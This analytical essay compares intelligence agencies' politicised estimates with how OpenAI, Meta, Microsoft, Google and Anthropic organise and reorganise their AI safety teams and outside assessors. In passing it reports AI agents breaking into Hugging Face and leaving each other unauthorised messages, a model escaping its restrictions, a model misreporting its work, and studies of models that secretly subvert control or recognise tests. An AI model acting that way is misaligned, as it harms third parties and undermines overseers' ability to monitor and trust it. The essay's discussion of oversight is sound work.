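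In *Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process* (2003), Davis tried to define how far officials could legitimately question analysts. He thought officials could ask them to re-examine a judgement, reconsider their confidence in it, argue the opposite case, or consider how an event might happen instead of whether it would. Officials could also consult other experts and reach their own conclusions. But they could not force analysts to change a judgement, attribute to them a confidence they didn't have, or attack their competence in public to avoid defending a policy.

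Davis also warned that repeated requests for revision could push a conclusion further towards the policy than the evidence justified. No single request would break his rules, so someone has to count them. An AI company could record how often managers sent back each result and whether the result was good or bad for the launch.

### The estimates of Iraq's weapons

The best-known dispute over politicised intelligence concerns Iraq. The misjudgement that the WMD Commission investigated helped justify the American and British invasion of March 2003. In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the American think tank FPRI, Rovner argues that policymakers changed the estimates mostly indirectly.

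According to the essay, until mid-2002 analysts suspected that Iraq still had some banned weapons but were candid about how little they knew. Policymakers then began asking about the same issues repeatedly. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said that ambitious analysts who kept hearing "Keep looking!" would start to focus on what policymakers wanted to hear.

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies jointly reported that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical weapons. No earlier estimate had exceeded 100 tons, and the agencies based the new upper figure on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. Three days later the CIA published a public version that left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements among the agencies. After that, revising the estimate would have meant publicly admitting a mistake. United Nations inspectors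 returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived weapons programme, but neither American nor British analysts seriously reconsidered their main assumptions.

The official inquiries reached a different conclusion about pressure. In July 2004 a Senate committee reported unanimously that policymakers had not pressured analysts to politicise their work, according to War and Decision, a website for the memoir of Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official involved in the dispute. The WMD Commission interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials and had unrestricted access to the documents behind the agencies' judgements. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes its finding that the analysts "universally agreed" that political pressure had never made them alter a judgement. The same passage adds that they worked in "an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional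 wisdom".

The Commission had not investigated how policymakers used the intelligence they received. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* records that the Commission had no authority to do so.

The Commission found no politicisation, even under a broad CIA definition that covers any unprofessional manipulation of information or judgements. Slate's *The Big Idea* therefore isn't quite fair when it objects that the Commission counted only explicit demands. But the broad definition would still miss an analyst who sincerely came to share the prevailing view. Asking analysts whether pressure had changed their minds is also a weak test, since people often don't know why they changed their minds and may not want to say if they do know.

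Rovner's account also has a gap. He shows convincingly that the estimates became more confident without much new evidence, but the White House was not the only possible cause. The agencies had failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and analysts who feared missing another threat might have assumed the worst without any encouragement.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also highlighted the Commission's finding that the daily reports to the president seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep their most important customer interested. Analysts did this without being threatened because, like any adviser, they wanted an audience.

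### Did distance protect anyone?

British intelligence works more closely with policymakers than American intelligence does, but both countries produced exaggerated estimates, which suggests that organisational distance didn't protect findings. Across six cases since the 1960s, Rovner found that domestic politics explained politicisation better than organisational factors did. In his account, leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and face a group at home that could defeat it. He studied only six cases and picked most of them because politicisation had occurred, so they can't show how often closeness does no harm.

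The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented from the conclusion in the estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau worked unusually close to its customers, a small group of senior diplomats whose concerns its analysts knew well. The Arms Control Association reports that the bureau's head, Carl Ford, told senior officials before the invasion that the conclusion might be wrong. The CIA, which has its headquarters outside Washington, was confident that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

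This is a single case, and the bureau may have found it easier to stay independent because diplomats were less committed to a war than the Pentagon was. That would fit Rovner's theory that what the customer wants matters more than how close the customer is. The theory suggests that pressure on an AI company's safety findings will be greatest after executives have announced a launch or promised the public that a model is safe, particularly if critics are waiting for a mistake. A company could have testers write down their conclusions before any such announcement.

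### Ethics staff and Meta's researchers

Some technology workers were employed to find harm in their own companies' products before today's AI safety teams existed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, reports on about 25 interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches. Managers set numerical goals, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut the workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they depended on.

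People who raised a problem took a personal risk, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds. These workers dealt with product teams constantly but had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion and goodwill. If someone in that position objects too often, colleagues stop inviting her to meetings.

The interviews took place before most companies published safety frameworks, and many of the workers interviewed worked on issues such as fairness rather than catastrophic risk. Ali and colleagues also spoke mainly to ethics staff, and product managers might have described the same disputes differently. An AI safety team with numerical tests and a written role in the launch decision has at least a partial answer to two of the complaints.

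A later dispute at Meta concerned what researchers could write down. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about research into children's safety in the company's virtual reality products, and alleged that Meta had suppressed some of that research. Meta had tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects in 2021, weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. According to the report, the company suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal". One former researcher said that his manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

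Meta replied that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 of the division's studies on social issues since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of studies is good evidence against the charge that Meta stopped doing this research, but not against the charge about wording, since a company can approve 180 studies and still encourage researchers to write vaguely. But the advice about wording doesn't show how many findings researchers changed, and large companies routinely involve lawyers in sensitive work. Moving the researchers to another department might not have helped much, since they would presumably have received the same legal advice there.

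Meta tightened its rules after its own research had embarrassed it. This timing suggests that the problem was the risk that embarrassing findings could leak, which has little to do with product managers. A competitor that had done no such research had nothing to leak. An AI company that studies its models thoroughly takes the same risk as Meta.

### The case for working closely

The case for closeness is strong even for someone who takes all this seriously. Kent himself made part of it in a 1948 letter to the director of the CIA, which Kerbel and Olcott quote at length in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*. He wanted one of the agency's own analysts, rather than a liaison officer, to attend the staff discussions of the National Security Council. The analyst would learn exactly what the council needed, and the council would learn what the analysts could do, which might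 lead it to ask for something different. Kent thought an intermediary without expert knowledge would serve neither purpose well.

A safety tester who attends a product team's design meetings can ask for changes before anyone has written the code. If she hears that a coding assistant will be able to delete files, for example, she can ask for a confirmation step. An outsider who first sees the finished product can only ask the team to rebuild it. The engineers also learn that she can test an idea in an afternoon, so they ask her earlier next time. When OpenAI joined safety to research in 2026, it gave earlier involvement as a reason.

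Closeness to product teams also gives safety teams technical knowledge, which quickly goes out of date in a field that changes every few months. Donald Russell, an assistant secretary of state in the 1940s, warned that a research unit cut off from operations would probably produce "theoretical judgments with little basis in reality".

Working close by also helps safety teams give timely advice. Ray Cline, who ran analysis at the CIA in the 1960s, compared policymaking under President Eisenhower to American football, because analysts could contribute during the pauses between plays. Under President Kennedy it was more like basketball, where the players never stop moving, and according to Davis the analysts were often too late. AI development has also become more like basketball, because engineers change models continually. A safety team that waits for a formal review may find that its colleagues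 made the important choices weeks earlier.

Trust may be the most valuable benefit of working closely with product teams. Kent's officials discounted warnings because they knew analysts tended to exaggerate, and a stranger's warning is the easiest to discount. A product manager who has seen a tester dismiss nine alarms as false is more likely to stop work when the tester says the tenth is real. Trust also encourages engineers to volunteer bad news about their own work, which a company can't force them to do through reporting lines.

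Several reviews of American intelligence in 1996 concluded that the agencies had kept too much distance from their customers. Davis reports that a Council on Foreign Relations task force thought irrelevance was arguably a bigger problem than politicisation. A commission chartered by Congress agreed, after Davis told it that an analyst who ran no risk of being politicised was probably not doing the job. The commission considered the risk of politicisation manageable because several experts checked nearly every analysis, and some of them did not know what a particular customer wanted. Another of the 1996 reviews recommended Britain's closer system as a model. Six years later that system produced its own exaggerated account of Iraq's weapons, so quality standards and multiple reviewers were evidently not enough to prevent such errors.

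Much of the testimony for closeness is also weakened by coming from the people being advised. Paul Miller, who worked on Afghanistan at the National Security Council, wrote that he never heard a White House official complain that intelligence had come too close to recommending policy. Kerbel and Olcott take this as a sign that officials want more such help, and it probably is, but people also rarely complain that their advisers have become too agreeable. Similarly, product managers' delight with their safety team is evidence that the team is useful, but little evidence that it is still objective.

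### Which tasks need closeness and which need distance

Companies don't have to choose a single distance for everything a safety team does. Kent's lecture notes already suggest different arrangements for warning people and for judging evidence, and the other cases support a division roughly like this one:

| Task | Better done | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what to test | Close to the product | Engineers know what has changed and what the product can reach |
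| Building and repairing safeguards | Close to the product | Repairs are cheaper before the design is settled |
| Warning about a new danger | Close to the product | The warning works only if the recipient believes it and acts |
| Deciding whether a result is good enough | At a distance | The judge should not gain from a particular answer |
| Choosing which results to check again | At a distance | Checking only bad news makes dangerous models more likely to pass |
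| Writing the conclusion that leaders read | At a distance | Qualifications disappear when the writer wants a launch |

Researchers doing long-range work need access to current models and the people who build them, but a product manager shouldn't choose their questions, especially when they are studying whether the company's whole approach could fail.

Even when a task requires distance from the product team, testers need access to the team's work. A tester who decides whether a safeguard works has to be able to run it, read the logs and question the engineers who built it. She doesn't need a share in the launch bonus or a part in designing the safeguard. Engineers could still suggest tests, as long as someone else decides whether there are enough of them.

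A small company can separate these tasks without hiring two teams. Davis suggested lending analysts to policymakers for a year or two, or even for a day or a week, as long as nobody presented their work there as an intelligence assessment. Similarly, half of a twelve-person safety team could help build the safeguards for one launch while the other half judged them, and the halves could swap for the next launch. Everyone would keep up with the product without judging their own work. But a tester would have some reason to be lenient with colleagues who will judge her own safeguard in three months.

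Swapping roles also doesn't help if both halves share a mistaken belief, as the analysts and the Soviet experts did in 1962. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that the missiles were coming. Kent thought McCone would have persuaded nobody even if he had been in Washington when the estimate was written, because he had only an intuition. A safety team could give one person enough time and computing power to build the best case that the team's favourite assumption is wrong. That person would have test results to show, which are harder to dismiss than an intuition.

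## What reorganisation does to safety teams: OpenAI and other companies, 2023 to 2026

Arrangements like these take time to work. A product manager trusts a tester's judgement only after it has proved right over several launches, and the two halves of a team need two launches to swap roles once. OpenAI's safety staff have rarely had that long, because the company reorganised them at least seven times between December 2023 and August 2026, usually by moving people to other teams.

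Moves like this can weaken safety work even if everyone keeps a job. Suppose the company in the invented example splits up its twelve-person safety team a month after the launch, sending people to the coding group, research and a policy office. The next model switches off its log in 2 of 40 sessions. The tester who notices now works in the coding group and has never seen the coding assistant's numbers, so she thinks this is a small new fault when it is probably the old one. The former head of safety, who had planned to run a longer retest, now writes policy. The tester's new manager has a feature to ship and isn't sure who should hear about the problem. The tester may also wonder whether her old team was split up because it had annoyed somebody.

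The company has lost a named owner for the risk, a way to report bad news, some shared knowledge, a priority and part of the tester's trust. The organisation chart shows only that twelve people have new managers. A reorganisation can also improve all of these. For example, if the tester now sits beside the engineer who wrote the filter, they might fix the fault within a week.

### OpenAI's five safety teams

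OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a successor that December and divided the work among three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. Two other teams prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

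| Team | Task | Leaders and reporting line | Life | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find out how to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| AGI Readiness | Work out whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage, who advised executives and the board | Until October 2024 | Brundage resigned and OpenAI spread the staff among other teams |
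| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam, whom Sam Altman appointed | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Make released models safe | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain; under the head of research and safety since July 2026 | Since 2023 | Still exists |
| Preparedness | Measure catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro; inside Safety Systems by December 2025 | Since 2023 | Disputed |

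Superalignment looked like the best protected of the five. One of its leaders, Sutskever, was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and nearly all the successful ventures in O'Reilly and Tushman's study had a senior sponsor of this kind. But in November 2023 Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who was back in charge five days later. According to the Obsolete Newsletter, Sutskever never returned to the office before formally leaving in May 2024. A sponsor who has lost a fight with the chief executive probably can't do much for a research team.

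Leike resigned that month. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote of disagreements with OpenAI's leadership, according to Fortune (2025). John Schulman, another co-founder, led the company's alignment work until August, when he left for Anthropic. Responsibility for that work therefore changed hands twice in about three months.

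Brundage's responsibilities had been shrinking before his team closed. Meyer reports that Brundage once worked on safety testing methods and on national and international AI policy, but by the end dealt only with a possible superhuman AGI. Newly hired policy executives had taken over other subjects. A team's work can change this way without an announcement, because each new hire takes over one subject and the team keeps its name.

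OpenAI moved Brundage's economic researchers under its new chief economist, and Brundage worked with Achiam to transfer some other projects to Mission Alignment. That team's task, as described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, was much closer to Brundage's than to Superalignment's, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor. Treating it as Superalignment's successor makes it look as though OpenAI closed the same technical programme twice. When Mission Alignment closed, Achiam became "chief futurist", and he resigned a few months later.

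### The pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team never got it, according to a Fortune report cited by The Obsolete Newsletter.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 of them to a safety team and triples its total every year. Those 20 units are less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. If "over four years" means that the team gets 5 units each year, its share after one year is under 2 percent.

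The announcement also set no amount for any particular year. Leaders who refused a request in the first year could sincerely say that most of the computing time would come later. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which left nobody whose job was to claim the rest. A firmer pledge would fix a share of the current total for each quarter and name somebody outside the research organisation to report whether the team received it. It would also need to specify what happens to the computing time if the team closes.

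### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders most often. Mądry, a professor at MIT, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had given him another job in its research organisation (*OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

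Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. About eight months later, Candela stepped down and joined a healthcare team as what he called an intern so he could write code again. OpenAI did not announce the change, which became public through his LinkedIn page in April 2025. A spokesperson then said OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

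Eight months later, in December 2025, Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at OpenAI, offering $555,000 a year plus equity and warning applicants that the job would be stressful (Fortune, 2025). The new head would work within Safety Systems, run tests of dangerous abilities and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Scandinaro left Anthropic to take the post in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had gone most of a year with nobody publicly in charge of the team behind its published framework for catastrophic risk.

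Another former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. This is one person's memory, but a company that reassigns responsibility for a promise three times can easily lose track of it. The FDA's drug safety office had a similar problem, with eight directors in ten years.

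### The merger of July 2026

The reporting line of OpenAI's whole safety organisation changed twice in 2026. In the spring, Altman handed direct oversight of safety to the research chief, Mark Chen, while security went to the company's president, Greg Brockman, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. That article is a minor website's summary of a report by The Information, so the details may not be fully reliable.

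The July change is better documented. Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff he was leaving. Jain became interim head and reported to Glaese. In a memo that Wired saw, Chen wrote that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. As a result, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). To address this, he wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development".

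Frequent launches do make coordination harder, as Chen says, but they also put more pressure on a manager who answers for both research and safety. So they are a reason to keep the safety team close to research and also a reason to make it independent. Critics cited no evidence either, but they pointed out that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately.

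The merger also added two managers, Chen and Glaese, between a biological risk specialist and Altman, the chief executive. Previously there had been only a head of preparedness and a head of Safety Systems. If each manager passes on four serious warnings out of five, as assumed earlier, 64 percent of the specialist's warnings would have reached Altman before the merger and 41 percent would reach him after it. Warnings can also reach him through the Safety Advisory Group, which matters more now that the management chain is longer.

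Wired reported the merger on 10 July, one day before OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face and more than a week before the company found out. So the merger can't have been a response to the attack, although some later accounts treat the two as connected.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Several journalists repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and other outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

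The two accounts agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject. OpenAI listed three areas (cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI that improves itself) and said that all the leaders report to Jain, whom it now called its head of safety. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Scandinaro stayed and now works on AI that improves itself, so he seems to have gone from leading the whole team to working on one part of it.

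Whether the three subject leaders under Jain still form a team remains in dispute. The answer depends on details OpenAI hasn't published, such as whether the three share a budget, who moves people between subjects and whether anyone below Jain has overall responsibility. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial, and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a head of Preparedness. On this evidence, "disbanded" fairly describes the loss of the central post but misleadingly implies that the work stopped.

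The team only supplied evidence on whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and others reviewed it and decided. TNW therefore overstates the team's role when it argues that a named team used to make that decision. The Safety Advisory Group still sees results from every subject, although TNW argues that no single team now has a complete view. But the group reviews what others bring to it and changes its chair every year. Sandhini Agarwal, its chair in 2025, left the company in July 2026.

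Dividing the work by subject suits a pathogen test, which clearly belongs to the biological lead, but it works less well for a danger that combines subjects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had strong hacking skills, but they also left each other messages that nobody had authorised, and it isn't obvious which of the three leaders would have followed that up. However, removing the head of preparedness takes one manager out of the route to Altman, which by the same calculation raises the share of warnings that reach him from 41 percent to 51 percent.

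In spring 2025, OpenAI also described the work as shared by several teams, in almost the same terms. Within a year it had paid a large salary to put one person in charge again. It hasn't explained why. The shared arrangement may have failed, or the work may have outgrown it. The company has now tried both arrangements twice in under three years, and neither has lasted long enough for anyone to judge it.

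### What happened after the merger

OpenAI stopped work more often after the merger. In the next three months it paused Astra, halted its most capable models for 11 days and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This seems to support Chen's case, because OpenAI should have become less willing to stop work if the merger had cost safety staff their influence. But the attack on Hugging Face came within days of the merger and would probably have made OpenAI more cautious however its teams were organised. Because both events happened in the same month, outsiders can't separate their effects.

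The missed warnings before the attack support Chen's diagnosis of poor coordination more than his remedy of moving safety closer to research. What some staff saw in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. But if The Information's report is right, safety had already moved under the research chief by then, and the warnings were still missed. The security team that dealt with the outage was in Brockman's division, which Chen's merger did not change.

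OpenAI later redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, and promised clearer rules on when employees must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. A company could adopt such rules whatever its reporting lines, and they would probably have helped more in May than a new vice president.

But the repair was incomplete. When a model in training got past its restrictions in September, the monitoring system alerted people but failed to shut the model off automatically, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes.

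Placing safety staff close to research seems most useful when everyone wants the same thing. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that misreported its own work, so involving safety staff early could only help. A harder case is when safety staff object to the research itself. In 2026, some safety researchers worried about new model designs that could raise performance but make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Those researchers now reported, through their managers, to the head of research, who had the most to gain from a better design. OpenAI's research leaders agreed publicly that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models, but the company had also released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. No safety objection is publicly known to have stopped a promising research direction since July, though outsiders might not hear about it if one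 had.

OpenAI has since added people with safety expertise outside that chain. Paul Christiano, known for his alignment research, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Mądry, who had left the company in May, returned in October after the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked him to work on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy. This gives Mądry direct access to Pachocki, one of the most senior people in the company, but neither man named a formal post, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). An adviser without defined duties may have influence without being responsible for any particular risk.

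### Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other companies have moved their safety staff closer to products and given reasons much like Chen's. Meta did so in November 2023, when it broke up a Responsible AI team created in 2019. The Information reported that most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Most of the team's work concerned problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users, so its breakup is only weak evidence about what happens to teams that test for catastrophic risk.

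In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and social risks in its apps. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But internal documents showed that it was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

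Automation may well improve reviews that people were rushing and doing badly. But the decision depends on the product team's answers, and a questionnaire doesn't allow for unplanned follow-up questions when an answer seems suspicious. The important choice is who decides that a product is low-risk. If the product team does, the people judging the risk are closer to the launch than they have been under any of OpenAI's reorganisations.

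Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, as the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported. An executive told staff that the work wasn't going away and that more of it would happen inside product teams. He also described strong pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Five months later Microsoft laid off the remaining members of the team.

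Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and people who had moved to product groups may have continued similar work. But the central team had no spare staff, and little of it was left to defend. After losing three quarters of its members in the name of integration, it was much easier to close than it would have been at full size.

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly moved the responsible AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the models are built. He put other responsible AI staff in a central trust and safety group and promised more investment in testing there. Of the cases here, this comes closest to dividing staff by task, with some working beside the developers and others at a distance. Safety reporting was still slow a year later, when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of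 the strongest models available. Obsolete noted that Google had not published a safety report for the model weeks after its launch.

In its best-documented reorganisation, in November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work while it delayed its next training run. Borrowed engineers can build safeguards quickly, but they may go back when the run starts, and the permanent staff would then have to maintain what they built. It would be useful to know how many are still doing safety work six months later.

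### Why departures prove little

Reports on these teams often count departures. Gizmodo compared running safety at OpenAI to drumming in Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. In the same article, Gizmodo conceded that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke left because OpenAI was weakening its safety procedures to release products faster.

People leave OpenAI for many reasons and in large numbers from every department, so a safety executive's departure in 2026 may be part of a wider change. By Business Insider's count, twelve executives had left that year by mid-August, including the heads of operations and revenue. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites one person who said people saw the exits as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That person is an anonymous insider, and the explanation is convenient for the company.

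Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 list 29 OpenAI authors, only five of whom still worked there in October 2024, according to the Obsolete Newsletter. That means roughly 30 percent left each year over about five years. At that rate, only a third of any group would remain after three years, so it isn't surprising that most of the safety leaders of 2023 have gone. The rate may be too high for the company as a whole, because the 29 included people who left together to found Anthropic.

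The 2024 departures went well beyond ordinary turnover. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Even with turnover of 30 percent a year, a team of 30 would lose about five people in six months. Leike's public complaint suggests why at least some of them left. But people also leave when a leader they like leaves, so the fourteen resignations can't be counted as independent judgments of the company.

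Silence from departing staff is also hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI required them to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares, which were often most of their pay. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a quiet exit in those years. Safety work doesn't always stop when someone changes employer. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

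The reasons people give for leaving are sometimes too vague to use as evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Jacob Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly when he resigned that September. His criticism may be right, but he did not leave a safety team. He had worked on training models, as he explained in a post that La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reproduced.

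David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches and the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI lost someone who knew why each clause of the framework was there. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and it had just done both. Robinson's complaint was about pace and overconfidence, which a new reporting line wouldn't necessarily change.

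Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its security staff suspected them of leaking details of model designs to an outside safety researcher and found that some of them had used disappearing messages, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

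The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and said that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor models. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Wang says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the message to remaining staff is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

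OpenAI may have had good evidence for the dismissals. It said that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and a company has to be able to protect its designs. But the effect on trust only partly depends on who is right. A tester who doesn't know which conversation with an outside assessor led to her colleagues' dismissal will probably tell assessors less. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving staff a written list of what they may share. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could also examine the evidence in private without relying on the research managers who defended the dismissals.

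## How outside assessors and internal auditors check a company's own testing

If OpenAI's testers tell outside assessors less after the dismissals, the assessors will have to find out more for themselves. They don't depend on OpenAI's managers for their careers, and they can call a test badly designed without having to keep working with its designer. But the company still decides what assessors see and for how long, and it usually has some control over what they publish.

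Until recently, outside testers mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst harm may happen during internal use, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise a test. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, therefore wants what companies call embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access to training records and monitoring systems.

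### Time and freedom to publish

Inside access is of limited use to assessors without enough time. The three investigators who examined the attack on Hugging Face had two days at OpenAI at first, then four more over two further visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all 70,000 of the agents' messages between them in six eight-hour days, each would have had to read about eight a minute. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

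In a second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. The two worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

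Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers can use a published weakness until somebody fixes it. In the principles for outside assessors it issued in September, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Companies also worry that an assessor could take their methods to a rival. These are good reasons to hide the details of a fault, but weaker reasons to hide that the company removed something.

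### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on the terms Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
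|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Selected models and snapshots, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
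| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, safety documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some of what it learns; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

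Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that hard tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. The company agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

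Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so, which makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding Apollo already has. But a tester who is afraid of her manager probably won't start a conversation that OpenAI has to know about.

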